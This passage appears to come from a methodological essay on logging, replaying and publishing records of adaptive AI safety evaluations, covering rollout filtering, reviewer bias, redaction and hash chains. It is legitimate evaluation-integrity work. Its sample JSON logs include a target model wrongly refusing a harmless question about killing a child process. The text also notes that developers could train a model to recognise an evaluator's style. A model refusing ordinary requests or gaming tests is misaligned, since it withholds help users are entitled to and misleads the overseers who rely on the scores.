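| All those started, if the ten unfinished ones would have shown the behaviour | 100 | 28 | 28% |

A report that gave only the first row would hide both the effect of the filter and the uncertainty from the unfinished rollouts. The filter could also change how two targets compare. If a second target showed the behaviour in 21 of 90 scored rollouts, and the filter removed five rollouts, including one of the 21, its rate would rise from 23 to 24 percent. It would look slightly worse than the first target before filtering and slightly better afterwards. Chance could easily explain gaps this small, but a reader should still be able to see that the filter reversed the order.

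Human edits can be just as important. Inspect keeps the earlier values when someone changes a score, and it stores the time, author and reason when someone marks a sample as invalid. If that sample belongs to a larger set of evaluations, Inspect reruns it the next time someone runs the set. Rerunning samples helps repair a broken test, but it biases the results if reviewers look for faults mainly in bad ones. Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts show the behaviour and a reviewer invalidates ten of those but none of the others. If the target's true rate is 20 percent, about two of the ten reruns will show the behaviour. The measured rate then falls from 20 percent to about 12 percent, and a reader can't detect the change unless the original rollouts are still in the record.

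### A worked record

In the earlier three-item test, the target passed item 1, and the rule chose item 3 over item 2. The event below records that choice and the failure that followed. Its field names are invented for this example.

```json
{
  "event": 2,
  "type": "item_from_bank",
  "history_seen": [{"item": "item-1", "score": 1}],
  "item": {"id": "item-3", "parent": null},
  "selection": {
    "rule": "highest information at current ability",
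    "ability_before": 0.487,
    "information": {"item-2": 0.234, "item-3": 0.625}
  },
  "response_file": "responses/0002.txt",
  "judgment": {"judge": "judge-v1", "verdict": "unsafe", "score": 0},
  "state_after": {"ability": 0.30, "standard_error": 0.70}
}
```

A reader can use the item parameters and the prior from the setup to recompute every number in this event except the judge's score, and to confirm that the software followed the rule.

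A reader who disagrees with the judge can change the score to 1 and get an ability of 1.21. The choice of item 3 remains correct because the software made it before the judge gave this score. If the reader changed the score on item 1 instead, the recorded choice would no longer follow the rule, and the recalculated ability would need a note explaining this.

The second event comes from a different test, in which an evaluator model looks for harmless requests that the target wrongly refuses. The parent, `new-7`, is a question about how to kill a program that has stopped responding, and the target refused to answer it.

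```json
{
  "event": 12,
  "type": "item_written",
  "history_seen": [{"item": "new-7", "verdict": "refused"}],
  "item": {
    "id": "new-9",
    "parent": "new-7",
    "text": "How do I kill a child process but keep its parent running?"
  },
  "writer": {
    "model": "evaluator-v2",
    "prompt_file": "prompts/writer-v3.txt",
    "temperature": 1.0
  },
  "rejected": [{"id": "new-8", "reason": "too similar to new-7"}],
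  "selection": {
    "rule": null,
    "stated_reason": "The target may be reacting to the word 'kill'."
  },
  "response_file": "responses/0012.txt",
  "judgment": {"judge": "judge-v1", "verdict": "refused", "score": 0},
  "state_after": {"items_given": 8, "items_left": 42}
}
```

A reader can check the remaining budget here (50 items minus the eight given so far), compare the new item with its parent, and ask another judge whether the response was a refusal. Nobody can recompute the item's text from the earlier events, because the evaluator model might write something different if run again. The `rule` field is therefore empty, and the model's explanation has its own field.

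That explanation does not prove why the model wrote the item, because the model may have repeated a common type of question from its training data and then produced a plausible reason. Similarly, the parent entry shows that the software gave the model the result for `new-7`, but not that the result influenced what the model wrote.

A researcher could test the explanation by calling the evaluator model 20 times with the recorded input, and another 20 times with the target's refusal replaced by a helpful answer. If 16 questions in the first set and 15 in the second contained "kill", the refusal probably had little influence on whether the model used the word. If the numbers were 16 and 3, the explanation would be much more credible. This experiment is possible only if the record contains the model's complete input, including its prompt.

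### Three levels of completeness

A long list of required fields could discourage evaluators from keeping any record. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the documentation in their framework. It seems sensible to divide the fields into levels, each including everything in the previous one.

| Layer | Minimum | Added at the replayable level | Added at the regenerable level |
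|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Behaviour definition, model versions, budget, stopping rule and, for ability scores, the item parameters and prior | Target and judge settings, the judge's prompt and the selection rule | Evaluator prompts and settings, policy code, software versions, the full bank and the calibration data |
| Event log | Item identifiers in order, judgments, and the status of every rollout that started | Exact inputs and responses, histories, parents, selection reasons, branches, edits and rejected candidates | Random draws, plus the complete input and output of every evaluator call |
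| Summary | Scoring rule, number of exclusions with reasons, and uncertainty | A list of the excluded rollouts, with results before and after filtering | Variation between repeated runs, if the evaluator has measured it |

With a minimum-level record, a reader can recompute the published score and see how many rollouts are missing from it. The record contains no item text, so an evaluator can publish it even for a very sensitive test.

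With a replayable record, a new judge can score the responses and an evaluator can give the items to another target. If a formula chose the items, a reader can also check each choice. If a model wrote them, the reader can see the model's input and output but can't confirm that the same input would produce the same item again.

Software that replays a run should stop when the replayed steps no longer match the record. Petri now raises an error when this happens. Without this error, a replay could continue with a mixture of old and new events, and a researcher might mistake the result for a reproduction.

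A record at the regenerable level contains enough information to rerun the procedure and get new items, as long as the evaluator model is still available. A Bloom seed configuration alone doesn't reach even the minimum level, because it contains no judgments.

The replayable level seems the right default for a published safety comparison. The minimum level is enough to check the arithmetic, but most disagreements about safety scores are about the items or the judge. The regenerable level is better when an evaluator claims to have measured a general tendency, because others will want to see whether new items give similar results.

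### Every item or only the configuration

A file that stores only the configuration is small, contains few harmful details and doesn't expose the items to anyone who might train a model on them. It can be enough to recreate the items if a program produces them from templates and a random seed, and someone preserves the program and all the software it depends on. But a fixed seed wasn't enough for HELM's Entity-Matching test, so it would still be safer to store the items or at least a code that identifies each one.

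When a model writes the items, a record of the configuration can't replace a record of the items, because a new run will produce different ones. Storing the results also costs little compared with running the test again. Bloom's four published benchmarks involved 19,200 conversations (four behaviours, 16 models and three sets of 100). If each took up 80 kilobytes, or roughly 20,000 tokens of English, together they would take up about 1.5 gigabytes.

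Rerunning evaluations is expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their repository would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one. They assume 1,000 short questions per evaluation and include an allowance for judging. An adaptive conversation would usually cost more than a single short question, because two models process and generate text at every turn.

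Complete logs can become large if the software saves the entire input for each model call. Suppose a conversation has 30 turns, and in each turn the evaluator model writes a 300-token message and the target writes a 300-token reply. The conversation contains 18,000 tokens, but every call includes the earlier messages again, so the inputs to all 60 calls total 531,000 tokens, almost 30 times as many. UK AISI reduced this problem in version 0.3.206 of Inspect, which stores repeated messages only once. Inspect also discards some information by keeping at most the first 100 lines of each output from a sandbox, the isolated environment in which a target can run code.

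*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing item-level data should be normal whenever it is legal and ethical. The responses already exist after a test, so the extra work is mainly converting, checking and uploading them. OpenEval shows that this is feasible on a large scale, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

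The paper also describes an error that an average score would hide. One part of bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, is meant to test deduction by asking which animal another animal fears. But the models' results on these items formed three groups that nearly matched the correct answers: sheep, wolf, and either mouse or cat. The scores therefore depended partly on which animals the models tended to name. An evaluator model that favoured certain answers could introduce the same problem into an adaptive test.

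Evaluators who use adaptive tests have a further reason to share item data. Each item gets fewer responses than in a static test, so they need to pool their records to find faulty items. If 100 targets answered all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, each question would receive 100 answers. If each target answered only 48 of them, each question would receive about six answers on average, which is too few to tell whether it is faulty.

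Evaluators also have good reasons not to publish everything. An adaptive test may find prompts that make current models give dangerous instructions, and publishing the transcripts would release both the prompts and the instructions. Example transcripts can also include private conversations. Published items may enter training data. This matters less for generated items than for a fixed bank, because the next run can use new ones, but a developer could still train a model to recognise the evaluator's style or the situations it uses most often.

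The position paper replies that openness can help developers remove known test items from their training data and help others investigate suspected leaks. The first benefit depends on developers wanting to remove the items. For safety tests, it seems best to store every event privately and decide separately who can see each part, since the risks are reasons to restrict access to a record but not to delete it.

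### Redaction, controlled access and hashes

Redaction means removing sensitive text while leaving the rest of the record in place. An evaluator could replace a harmful response with a short description, such as "instructions for making a toxin, 640 words, withheld", and keep the event's number, item parameters and judgment. Deleting the whole event would be worse, because readers would not know the rollout existed.

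Redacting item text has little effect on ability scores. The calculation in the three-item example never uses that text, so an evaluator can publish the difficulties, discriminations and judgments while keeping the items themselves secret. Readers can then check every selection and the final estimate. They still have to trust that the items test the right behaviour and that the judge read the responses correctly.

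Controlled access lets some people check those things too. The position paper suggests giving material to researchers who register and accept conditions, with identity checks where necessary. It also suggests keeping some items permanently private for later tests and releasing others after a fixed delay, such as one evaluation cycle. It acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well these safeguards work in practice.

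Delaying release helps prevent training on test items, because an evaluator can release them after retiring the test. It helps less with dangerous instructions, which may be just as harmful a year later. For a working attack on a particular model, a delay is moderately useful, since the developer may have fixed the weakness by then. Evaluators should therefore set different release rules for different kinds of text instead of one release date for the whole record.

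Hashes, the codes that Every Eval Ever uses to match items, can also help readers check withheld material later. Even a small change to a file completely changes its cryptographic hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. If an evaluator publishes the hash of a secret item and releases the item later, anyone can confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published.

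Every Eval Ever can also store a checksum and a row count for the file of individual items, which a reader can use to detect damage or missing rows. The item hash covers only the prompt and the reference answer. The format's converter for Inspect builds the prompt text from the user's messages, so two items could have the same hash even if the target had different standing instructions for each. An adaptive record should therefore also have a hash of the complete input, including instructions and tools.

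A plain hash doesn't keep an item secret if the item comes from a public bank, because someone can hash every item in the bank and look for a match. To prevent this, the evaluator can add a long random string to the item before computing the hash, and reveal the string only when releasing the item.

A hash also can't prove that the target received an item, that the response came from the named model or that the judgment was correct. It doesn't prove when someone created a file, unless an independent party recorded the hash at the time. Most importantly for an adaptive test, it can't prove that the record is complete. An evaluator could run 100 rollouts, delete 40 and publish valid hashes for the other 60.

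Leaving rollouts out of the record is harder if the evaluator publishes a numbered list of planned rollouts before the run and accounts for every number afterwards. If each logged event includes the hash of the previous event, later deletions also become visible, provided that someone outside the team has a copy of the final hash. Neither method would reveal a practice run that the evaluator never logged. To rule that out, an independent organisation would have to run the test itself or control access to the target.
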